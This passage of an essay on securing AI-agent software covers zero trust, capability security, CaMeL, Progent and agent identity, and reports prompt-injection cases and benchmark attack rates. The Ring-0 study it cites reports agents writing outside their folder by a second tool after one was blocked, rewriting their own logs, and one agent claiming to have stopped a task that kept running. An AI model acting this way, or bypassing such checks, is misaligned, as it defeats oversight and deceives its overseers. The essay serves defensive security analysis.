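After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages, starting with a small group of computers and checking its effects before sending it to a larger group or withdrawing it. It also gave customers more control over when and where updates arrive. If the July 19 update had gone first to 1% of the devices it eventually affected, and CrowdStrike had waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In Christiano's terms, staged release lowers ρ, the harm from one bad decision.

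Staged release works well for crashes because they are hard to miss. A release that copied card numbers, as the altered British Airways script did, could pass through every stage unnoticed. Staged release also gives the shop another component to protect, because whoever controls the release system can skip the stages and send a hostile update to every machine. This is one reason to treat patch distribution as high-stakes.

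Rolling back to an earlier version can remove faulty software but cannot undo everything the software has done. CrowdStrike withdrew its bad update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that connected later but did not revive those that had already crashed. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows computers running its Falcon software were back online. Similarly, if a refund script overpays customers, the shop can restore the old script in minutes but may then spend weeks asking for the money back.

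To detect faults that cause no visible disruption, the shop needs evidence its own software cannot alter. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard of this kind for voting systems, called software independence, which requires that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in an election's result. Paper ballots that voters have checked are one way to meet the standard. Officials can count a random sample by hand to check whether the ballots support the machine's result, without knowing whether the voting software is correct.

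The shop could check refunds in a similar way. The patient thief adds 50 false refunds a day to about 250 genuine ones, so one refund in six is false. Each day, staff could pick 20 refunds at random from the bank's statement and compare them with return slips that customers signed on paper. The chance that all 20 would be genuine is (5/6)²⁰, or less than 3%. These checks would probably expose the theft within a day or two, while the daily limit alone would have let it continue all year.

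The method works only if the records are independent of the software. A list of returns compiled by the refund agent would not help, because the agent could invent entries to match its refunds. The method also finds harm only after it has happened, so it is most useful when someone can correct the result. Election officials can recount paper ballots, and the shop can absorb a day of false refunds or try to recover them.

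Leaked data is harder to deal with because copying leaves the original in place. Nothing was missing from British Airways' records after the attacker took card numbers, and discovering the theft did not make the numbers secret again. The shop can reduce this risk by storing less data. The PCI guidance that the ICO quoted against the airline gives the rule as "if you don't need it, don't store it".

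## Checking every request under zero trust

The second premise requires every path to a high-stakes operation to include a check, even as the software changes. A reference monitor makes these checks. It must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. These three criteria come from the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. The first is also a design principle, called complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to consist of several gates, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens. But each extra gate adds code and settings, so covering every path can make the monitor harder to verify.

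### From the network's edge to the single resource

For a long time, organizations put their main check at the edge of the network. A firewall kept strangers out, but anyone who got past it could reach much of what was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an airport. Passengers go through security once and then mingle in the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted.

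Their publication, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the main ideas of zero trust, a security design that decides each request by identity and context rather than granting access based on network location. It assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, and it keeps the trusted area as small as possible by checking requests close to each resource. On the shop's old network, the search page could connect to the production database although it had no need to. Under zero trust, the database has its own gate, which blocks the search page.

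Google's BeyondCorp was an early large deployment of zero trust. Google started it after attackers broke into its network in 2009, and described it publicly in 2014. Google put internal applications on the open internet behind a proxy that checked each employee's identity and the condition of their computer. Employees had no more access from a Google office than from a café.

Zero trust requires more gates than the chokepoint proposal. According to Rose and colleagues, older US government programs enforced mostly fixed rules at large "choke points" because that achieved the most for the effort. Zero trust replaces these with many smaller gates, so the shop would need one in front of every important resource, not just the three it started with. The gates can run the same code and leave decisions to one central component, so the shop need not read many different programs, but it would have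 more settings to get right. It could save work by putting one gateway in front of a group of resources, but NIST warns that such a gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually.

### One request to change the database

Suppose AI wrote the shop's stock service, which records deliveries. A truck brings 400 kettles, and the service needs to change a number in the production database from 12 to 412. In NIST's design, the request goes through these steps:

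1. The stock service is the subject, NIST's term for a person or program that wants access. It contacts the policy enforcement point, which is the gate in front of the database. The database accepts connections only through this gate.
2. The gate forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine for a decision.
3. The engine consults its sources. Identity records show that the service may edit stock numbers but not orders or customer details. An inventory shows that its server has the latest security updates. The engine also looks at the database's own access rules, reports of current attacks and the service's past behavior.
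4. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator creates a credential for this session and tells the gate to open a connection.
5. The service changes the number to 412. The gate monitors the connection and closes it when the work is finished or the time runs out.
6. If a warning arrives during the session that attackers have compromised a package the service uses, the engine can withdraw its approval. The administrator then has the gate cut the connection.

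The engine can combine its sources by requiring a request to meet every condition or by adding up a score. Suppose the shop gives 40 points for a confirmed identity, 30 for an up-to-date server, 15 for a usual time of day and 15 for usual behavior, and approves anything above 70. An attacker who controls the stock service on its own server during working hours scores 85, even if the service behaves strangely. An engine that required all four conditions would refuse the request, but it would also refuse a genuine delivery that arrived at midnight.

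NIST prefers engines that take past behavior into account. In its example, a personnel clerk usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the system raises an alert when the number suddenly exceeds 100. Comparing requests with past behavior works less well when AI keeps rewriting the software. If the stock service starts reading order histories, an attacker may have taken it over, or the repair agent may have just added a feature. Someone has to find out which, but the shop adopted chokepoints because it had too little time for checking.

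Zero trust also falls short of complete mediation. NIST defines it in terms of a decision on each request, but NIST's principles grant access for a session and accept that the requester may have passed a check only "sometime recently". If the gate checked only the opening of a connection, the stock service could then send a thousand unchecked commands to the database. A gate that checks each command has to understand the database's language, which makes the gate larger and harder to verify.

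### Keeping new code behind the gate

Zero trust protects the second premise well against one threat, the nightly refund script that contacts the bank directly. If only the payment gate holds the key to the bank account, the script fails even if the shop never finds or reads it. The same is true of a new service that tries to bypass the database's gate. Because the restriction applies at the resource, it still works when AI rewrites everything else.

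Checking every request protects only the resources behind a gate. Suppose the repair agent gets access to the live servers and copies the production database to test a faster search page. The copy holds the same customer addresses and may have no gate. Rose and colleagues want organizations to catalog their equipment, users, business processes and data flows before they introduce zero trust. They also expect most organizations to mix zero trust with older perimeter defenses indefinitely. If AI adds a service every week, the catalog will soon be out of date. It is safer to block all access to a new resource until someone has written a policy for it.

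Requests from customers are also difficult to check. NIST's principles apply to work within an organization or with its partners, not to anonymous members of the public. The shop can require customers to log in, but it can hardly refuse a refund because a customer's phone needs an update. The engine therefore has much less information about the people who request refunds than about the stock service.

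### The threats NIST lists

Rose and colleagues describe seven threats to a zero-trust system. One is subversion of the decision process. Nothing connects without approval from the policy engine and policy administrator, so a person who can edit the engine's rules could open the database to anyone, by mistake or on purpose. An attacker who controls the policy administrator could do the same. NIST advises configuring and monitoring both components properly, and logging and auditing every change. This makes misuse easier to notice, but the shop still has to trust its decision point. Zero trust concentrates trust there, so the fourth premise, that the check withstands attack, is especially important.

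Denial of service is a threat for the same reason. If the decision point is available 99.9% of the time, the shop still spends almost nine hours a year unable to open new connections to its database. NIST suggests running copies in several places or using a well-secured cloud service, but notes that cloud services fail too. If the shop let requests through whenever the engine did not answer, an attacker could switch off the check by overloading the engine.

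With stolen credentials, an attacker can do whatever the account's owner may do. The main benefit of zero trust is that it limits how far the attacker can get from there. NIST's claim that it prevents a compromised account from moving through the network is too strong. Suppose the shop has 40 services and each may contact two others. On an open network, an attacker who controls one service can contact the other 39. Under zero trust the attacker can contact only two, but if both have flaws, the attacker can take them over and continue, reaching as many as six services after two steps and 14 after three. Each step needs another flaw, but AI agents that copy mistakes from the code around them may have put the same flaw in many services.

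Three of the threats concern information and suppliers. The shop may be unable to read encrypted traffic on its own network. An attacker who sees its stored logs and access rules can learn which accounts are most worth stealing. The shop may depend on one supplier's data formats and find it very expensive to switch after that supplier has a security problem.

The last threat involves automated tools, including AI, that help run the security system. In 2020 NIST warned that an attacker might trick such a tool into granting access. It noted that a tool may need only a stored key where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity, and said that how to verify the identity of these tools was an open issue.

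Zero trust does not guarantee protection against mistakes by a program that has permission to act. If the stock service writes 4,120 instead of 412, the engine will probably allow the write because the service's identity, server and permissions are all valid.

### When an AI agent acts for a person

Unlike the stock service, which always acts for the shop, the refund agent may act for many people. Suppose Maria, a clerk, gives the agent her password so that it can issue refunds. The gate can no longer distinguish the agent from Maria, and the logs will record the agent's mistakes as hers. The agent can also do everything Maria can, because it now has ambient authority, meaning permission that a program has because of who runs it.

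NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments, reports that this kind of sharing has quickly become common. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. Maria could then delegate one task without sharing her password. The agent would receive a token, a digital credential that names both Maria and the agent and permits one refund of up to $80 on one order. The gate could refuse the refund if either Maria or the agent lacked the right to issue it. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, already supports much of this, and its Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more detailed permissions.

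Credentials for agents should also expire quickly. If a thief steals a five-minute token at a random moment, it will work for another two and a half minutes on average, while a key that lasts a year will work for another six months. But at ten requests a second, the thief could still make 1,500 refunds of $80 in two and a half minutes and take $120,000. If the token covers a single refund and the gate accepts it only once, the loss is at most $80. The shop therefore needs permissions that are narrow as well as short-lived. It can also bind a token to a secret key that stays with the agent, so that a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself.

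Whoever can forge these tokens can satisfy every gate that trusts them, so the issuer becomes another chokepoint. In September 2026, NIST finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

Asking Maria to approve each action, though seemingly simpler, could lead her to click "allow" by reflex. In its August post, NIST warns that this happens to people who receive too many requests, and that it makes the record of their approval meaningless. NIST does not treat narrow permissions as a complete solution either, because an agent with very limited access may still exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

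### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is trying to turn these ideas into practical guidance. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to apply zero trust to an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep a log that nobody can alter. Another question, which applies directly to the shop, is how an organization can set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

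The project would begin with agents that an organization runs itself, such as the shop's refund and repair agents. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help when a customer's personal AI agent asks the shop for a refund. Later work could cover agents that deal with the public, according to the paper. Businesses have little control over the identities of customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people, according to the August blog post. The FIDO standards group is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link an agent to its user.

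The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. NIST followed its August post with a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), announces a summary of the comments and a new online resource hub. The NCCoE now accepts comments continuously rather than by a deadline.

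The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide based on example systems it builds in its laboratories, but it is still gathering comments on the project. The shop can use existing standards to give its agents separate identities and short-lived tokens. It has no comparable standard for working out which permissions an agent needs for a task described in a sentence.

### Eleven attacks, sorted by principle

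*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven attacks that show some of the ways AI products have fallen short. Besides the excessive permissions and uncontrolled flows of information already described, it finds two attacks in which attackers tampered with something the system trusted. In one, text from an untrusted document or website got into ChatGPT's stored memories and caused the Mac app to send the user's later conversations to an attacker. Two more attacks depended partly on human error.

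Complete mediation failed in three cases, the attacks on Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek and one known as Terminal DiLLMa. The number may be higher, because assigning an attack to a principle takes judgment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to strangers but mistakenly exempted one, which an attacker could use to leak secrets from a developer's computer. The researchers class this as a failure of least privilege and information flow, although an unchecked path is also a failure of mediation. In their text, they also attribute the ChatGPT attack to excessive permissions, but their summary table omits this. The counts are therefore a rough guide to which protections were missing. They do not show how often each kind of failure occurs, because the researchers chose the attacks as examples.

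The same paper explains why a single gate has trouble covering everything an agent does. An operating system can detect that a program is writing to a file, but not that the file is a list of approved refunds. The shop's refund software can recognize a refund, but it can't detect commands the agent runs elsewhere. A rule such as "never approve a refund without a return" may therefore need checks at several levels, and the shop has to make sure that the agent has no route that avoids all of them.

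### How far today's coding agents meet the standard

In *Ring-0 by Default*, a more systematic study of agents, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a coding agent does the work of an operating system, because it manages files, starts programs, loads extensions and keeps records between sessions. Operating systems acquired protections for this work over five decades, while agents gained the same functions in about three years. The title refers to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor, because an agent by default acts with all the authority of the person who runs it.

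The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in agents.

| Finding | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 | The agent's version works in essentially the same way |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids |
| Changed | 14 | The function exists but behaves differently, like an activity log that the agent itself can rewrite |
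| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart |

Only four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections, and all four operate at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on. The totals are a poor measure of danger, because a missing debugging tool counts as much as a missing barrier between trusted and untrusted instructions. Most of the findings come from the researchers' reading of documentation and designs rather than from tests.

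The researchers ran 13 experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script replaced the model to test what the surrounding software would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the same real model made the decisions for all three products. The results matched the researchers' analysis for 16 mechanisms, added detail for seven, and changed the finding from missing to degraded for two.

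The clearest failure of complete mediation involved files. At their loosest permission settings, all three products let the agent write outside its assigned folder by at least one route. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked such writes, but in all five runs with a real model the agent wrote the file with a different tool, in four of them after the file tool had blocked an attempt. By default, Codex CLI confined the agent with a sandbox and Claude Code asked for permission, so users can avoid some of this exposure by keeping the default settings.

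In another experiment, when an agent started a second agent to help with a task, the helper could write outside the folder whenever its parent could, in all 45 runs. NIST wants permissions to narrow as one agent delegates to another, but here they did not. In a test of how sessions end, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task whose process was still running. If the shop withdraws an agent's permission halfway through a job, it needs to cut the connection at the gate rather than rely on the agent's report that it has stopped.

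The agents' records were unreliable too. All three products treated a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user, though planting one requires access to the user's files. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own activity logs under their loosest permission settings. Agents also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, but a false date in a note changed none of their decisions in 30 runs. The shop's payment gate should therefore keep its own log and use its own clock to decide whether a token has expired.

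Two of the products use a second AI model to approve or refuse actions. When Li and colleagues corrupted or withheld that model's replies, the monitor blocked the action in all ten cases, as a gate should when its decision point fails, though it took one to three minutes. But both monitors read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stored its monitor's decision in a file the agent could change. The researchers did not test whether an agent could persuade a monitor to approve a harmful action.

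These experiments show whether a barrier exists but don't measure how often attackers get past it. They used one model and particular versions of the products, with no person present to answer questions. Most tests with a real model had only five runs. Even when all five gave the same result, the true rate of that result could be as low as 57% at 95% confidence.

Li and colleagues also apply Anderson's criteria to common defenses. Rules in a model's instructions fail all three, because the model may ignore them, text from an attacker can override them, and nobody can verify what effect they will have. Checks outside the model do better, and they judge that a sandbox around the whole agent meets all three criteria. However, agents have escaped some sandboxes in use, so that rating fits a well-built sandbox better than it fits those.

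*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design that puts these checks outside the model. The model only suggests actions, and separate software decides whether to allow them and carries them out. This software applies fixed checks to each suggestion's format, permissions and budget, and refuses the action when its rules are unclear. The paper describes an architecture and reports no test of it in a setting like the shop's. It also acknowledges that some decisions, such as whether a document contains sensitive data, may still depend on a statistical classifier that can be wrong. If the classifier mistook a list of customer addresses for a product catalog, the gate would enforce that mistake.

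## Granting narrow authority through capability security

The third premise requires untrusted code to hold no more authority than its task needs. Capability security is meant to keep authority narrow by making a program present a specific right with each request.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that several people shared. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the idea, each running program had a list of capabilities. Each capability named one object, such as a section of memory, and stated what the program could do with it, such as read or write to it. A program could start a second one with an empty list and copy selected capabilities into that list, so people could test new code without risking their other work.

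### Two ways to record permissions

Suppose three of the shop's programs have these permissions:

| Program | Product list | Order history | Payment gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Read | None | None |
| Sales report | Read | Read | None |
| Refund agent | None | Read | Request refunds |

An access-control list records one column of this table. The list for the order history, for example, contains the sales report and the refund agent, each with permission to read. A capability system records the rows instead, so the refund agent holds one reference for reading the order history and another for requesting refunds, but none to the product list.

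*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two systems behave differently once programs use the permissions, although many people have treated them as equivalent because the table is the same either way. With an access-control list, a program names the resource it wants, and the system checks whether the program's account is on the list. The program never selects which of its permissions to use. This is called ambient authority, and Maria's agent had it when it used her password. With a capability, the program must choose a reference that both identifies the resource and grants access to it.

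Access-control lists also tend to be coarse. Administrators have to keep the names on them up to date, so in practice they list stable accounts, not every running program. If the shop runs 50 copies of the refund agent under one account, each copy can read every order that any of them needs. In a capability system, each copy can hold a reference to only the order it is working on.

### The confused deputy

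The classic example of ambient authority going wrong is a "nearly true story" that Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and saved them to a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a license to write to any file in SYSX, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

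Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote debugging information, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging information replaced the billing records.

The check worked as designed, but it tested the compiler's permissions when it should have tested the customer's. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the license and the customer, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

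Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information in SYSX, but some people might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to that file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the staff would have to update the compiler whenever they added another. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

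In a capability design, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Knowing the file's name would not help, because the compiler would not open files by name.

Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous later, when someone granted the license. The same could happen in the shop if the repair agent gives a program one more permission to make a feature work. Code that a reviewer approved last month could then become unsafe without changing.

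The shop's refund page can be confused much as the compiler can. It has permission to refund any order, and customers choose the order by entering its number. If the code does not check who placed the order, a customer can enter the number of a stranger's order and the page will refund it. Suppose 300 functions in the shop's code accept an order number and AI left this check out of 2% of them. The shop then has to find the six functions that expose strangers' orders.

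With capabilities, the login could give each session references to that customer's own orders, and the 300 functions would have no other access to orders, so the six missing checks would no longer matter. The shop would only have to get ownership right in the code that hands out the references, which is part of the login it already planned to review closely.

This works only if the shop removes the old access route. If the functions can still query the whole database through a shared account, the references do not limit what they can reach. Hardy warns that some systems that combined capabilities with traditional mechanisms suffered more from the disadvantages of both than they gained from the advantages. Most shops depend on operating systems and cloud services they did not design, so they will probably end up with such a mixture.

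### Passing rights on and taking them back

A program that holds a capability can delegate it by passing it to another program, or attenuate it by passing on a weaker right. Attenuation is nearly as old as the word "capability". In 1967, a group at the University of Chicago began designing a computer on which a program could copy a capability and give the copy fewer rights. In the shop, a refund agent with the right to read and refund one order could give a helper only the right to read that order's delivery date. Li and colleagues found no such narrowing in the coding agents they tested.

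Critics have objected that nobody can confine capabilities because programs can pass them around freely. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described a computer with two levels of secrecy. A program at the lower level saves a capability to write at that level in a low-level file. A program at the higher level reads the file and uses the capability it finds there to copy secrets downward. Miller and colleagues reply that this can happen only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Nearly all capability systems keep the two separate, so permission to read a file's data does not include permission to take capabilities from it. A program can then pass a capability only to programs it already has a capability to reach. If no chain of references connects the refund agent to the shop's advertising scripts, the agent cannot give them anything.

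A second objection is that nobody can take a capability back once a program holds it. This is literally true, but Miller and colleagues describe a workaround from 1974. The shop gives the refund agent a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the order, instead of a direct reference to the order. The shop can then end the agent's access by telling the forwarder to stop. The agent keeps its reference, but the reference no longer works for the agent or for any program the agent shared it with.

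In a 2015 mailing-list post, Peter Gutmann compared the paper to a defense of monorails or communism that relies on well-chosen examples and on theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice. This is too dismissive, because the paper cites working systems that confine programs, including KeyKOS, which Hardy helped build. Hardy reports that his group's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems because capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms.

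However, the reply on confinement is weaker for the shop than for KeyKOS. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's argument holds in any system that cannot distinguish transferring capabilities from transferring data. The shop's access tokens are strings of characters, so an agent that can see one can paste it into an email. The shop should therefore keep tokens out of the text its AI models read.

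Capabilities also cannot stop a program from misusing a capability it properly holds. As Miller and colleagues put it, "No security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) therefore distinguish authorization security, which stops forbidden actions, from overall safety, which would also stop harm from permitted ones, and claim only the former for their own design. Someone also has to decide which capabilities each program should get, which is especially hard for AI agents.

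### Fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything

AI agents are easy to confuse because a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, separates the two. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarize the complaint about order 5120 and email the summary to the shop's courier.

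1. A privileged model reads Maria's request but never sees the complaint. It writes a short program with four steps: fetch the complaint, have it summarized, look up the courier's address, and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the complaint.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter stores the summary with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
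4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels on the summary and the address against a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, these policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs whenever the program uses a tool.

If the complaint contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the privileged model never reads it, and the program has no step that sends the list. The planted text can still distort the summary, and if the plan already contains a choice, it can affect which path the program takes. It cannot add a new step.

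The labels guard against a different danger, which is that the plan itself may use data chosen by an attacker. Suppose Maria had asked the agent to email the customer's order details to whatever address the complaint gave. The plan would include that email, and an attacker could have chosen the address. But the address would carry a label showing that it came from the complaint, so a policy could stop the email. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and so differ from the references that Dennis and Van Horn called capabilities.

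CaMeL trusts the user's request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) identifies as a gap. The gap is large for the shop because some of the customers who ask its refund agent for money may be thieves. If the privileged model plans from a thief's message, it is following the thief's instructions. The shop could avoid this by writing the refund program itself, once, and treating everything a customer types as data.

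CaMeL's protection also does not automatically extend to agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to email a summary of job applicants to a coworker. Text planted in a database caused the group to also email the applicants' details to an outsider, because one agent treated untrusted data handed over by another as an instruction. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's data policies, which might have blocked the email. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a version that kept instructions and untrusted data separate at every handover.

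### Security and lost usefulness

Researchers often test these defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated office software, a chat service, a bank and a travel service. Each attack combines one of 97 user tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, with an attacker's goal hidden in data the agent may read. According to *PromptArmor* (2025), which presents another defense, AgentDojo scores both the task and the attack by comparing the final state of the simulated accounts with the expected one.

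Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but they give no figure for an unprotected agent. They attribute many of the failures to a default policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compare an unprotected agent with CaMeL and several other defenses on the same 15 models. Two of these other defenses, Progent and the researchers' own CapLite, restrict what an agent may do in different ways.

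Progent lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every use of a tool. Each rule names a tool and the values it may receive, such as refunds of up to $80 on order 5120, and software blocks anything that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the old and new rules. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but someone has to approve any change that adds them.

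CapLite relies on fixed code rather than rules written by a model. The code sorts tools by name and description into those that only read and those that change something. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model lists the changes it intends to make, and nothing can be added to that list later. The code allows each change only if the user's request states exactly whom or what it will affect, including any recipient or amount.

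| Defense | Who writes the rules | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | The agent's own model | 43.8% | 676 |
| CaMeL | The model writes the plan and CaMeL's developers wrote the policies | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | Fixed code | 28.1% | 0 |

CaMeL prevented more than 99% of the successful attacks but completed less than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. It also used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per task. But 13 of the 15 models were small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and they often wrote programs that did not run. One model did so in 68% of attempts. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of such failures fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, so CaMeL's drawbacks are probably much smaller with a strong model. The 67% in Tallam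 and Miller's paper is consistent with this, although the tests are not directly comparable.

Progent kept more of the agent's usefulness but let more attacks through. It did much better in its developers' own tests, reported in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. With every new permission approved automatically, to imitate a careless user, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes added permissions and so needed approval.

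Progent can be less safe with a larger model. When Xu and colleagues tested it with the Qwen3 family, the share of attacks that got past Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. The larger models followed planted instructions more often, and the rules they wrote did not make up for it.

CapLite's perfect score excludes 20 attacks that only tried to insert a sentence into the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not prevent. CapLite also does not control the wording of the messages an agent sends. It does poorly on tasks that require the agent to look something up. If Maria asks for a refund for "the customer who complained about the blue kettle", her request does not include the order number, so CapLite has to ask her to confirm it. The test counted such questions as failures, although a real user could have answered them. They account for only 8–12% of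 the failures. More often, the model's initial list left out a change that the task needed.

### The difficulty of writing policies

Each of these designs depends partly on a policy that can be wrong. A model can write a policy for each request, but then an unverified AI system sets the limits of its own authority. In tests by Xu and colleagues, attacks got past Progent's rules on 14 of the 15 models. Shi and colleagues require approval for new permissions partly for this reason, but nothing forces the initial rules to be narrow.

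People can write the policies instead, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent among other defenses, considers this error-prone. The work also grows with the number of tools. Each tool in CaMeL has its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules.

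A policy can also block attacks but keep the agent from completing much of its legitimate work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same software to enforce two policies on the AgentDojo benchmark, one using labels to restrict where information may flow and the other based on where data came from. Both kept the attack success rate below 1%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks under the label-based policy, compared with 62.5% under the other. With neither policy, and only a defense built into the benchmark, it completed 83.7%. An organization that measured only attacks would see little difference between the two policies, but its staff would notice the unfinished tasks immediately and might respond by granting the agent wider permissions.

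A policy that judges each step separately also misses dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading customer records and sending email. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a design that records what the agent has already done and blocks prohibited combinations. It also narrows an agent's permissions each time the agent delegates work. Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the results did not depend on the model resisting the attack. The share of AgentDojo attacks that stole data fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings. As with the other designs, the protection depends on someone having listed the dangerous combinations.

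### When nobody knows what the agent will need

The hardest objection to narrow permissions is that people may not know in advance what an agent will need. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, and concedes that this minimum may not be known in advance. The system it presents labels tools and databases beforehand and restricts how information moves between them, so nobody has to predict the agent's individual steps.

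*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, which stores software projects. A user asks a coding agent to summarize the open issues in one project. This takes two read-only tools. But if the user signs in with a common type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would solve this problem, but it might not let the agent repair the code if the user asked for that next. Asking for permission each time is a weak safeguard, since users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of such requests.

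Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents start with few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. The price rises as an agent approaches a forbidden combination, multiplied by 1/(1 − φ) if the agent already has a fraction φ of it. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the power to change something or send information out. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of these and 3 with two, and the system refuses to grant the third at any price. They have not yet tested the idea. Because an agent has no natural reason to save its budget, they rely on separate software to enforce the limits.

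Under their rule against combining these abilities, the shop's refund agent should not see private customer data, because it already reads complaints from strangers and can move money. It does not need customers' addresses to issue refunds, so the shop can withhold them without making the agent less useful.

Rules on data can also reduce how often an agent needs human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with such rules needed approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than a basic agent, while completing the same share of AgentDojo tasks. The basic agent could not identify which actions depended on untrusted data.

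The objection is much stronger for some agents than others. The refund agent does the same job thousands of times, so the shop can write its policy once, see which genuine requests the policy blocks, and correct it. The repair agent may have to work on the search page one day and the build scripts the next, and no short list of permissions will cover both. The shop can give the repair agent broad permissions where mistakes do little harm, such as over the files in its sandbox, and let its changes go live only after they pass a check the agent doesn't control.

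## Making the chokepoint itself withstand attack

A check protects the shop only if it keeps working under attack, which is the fourth premise. The proposal's main advantage here is that a chokepoint is small, so people have a realistic chance of building it correctly.

### Why size matters, and why counting lines misleads

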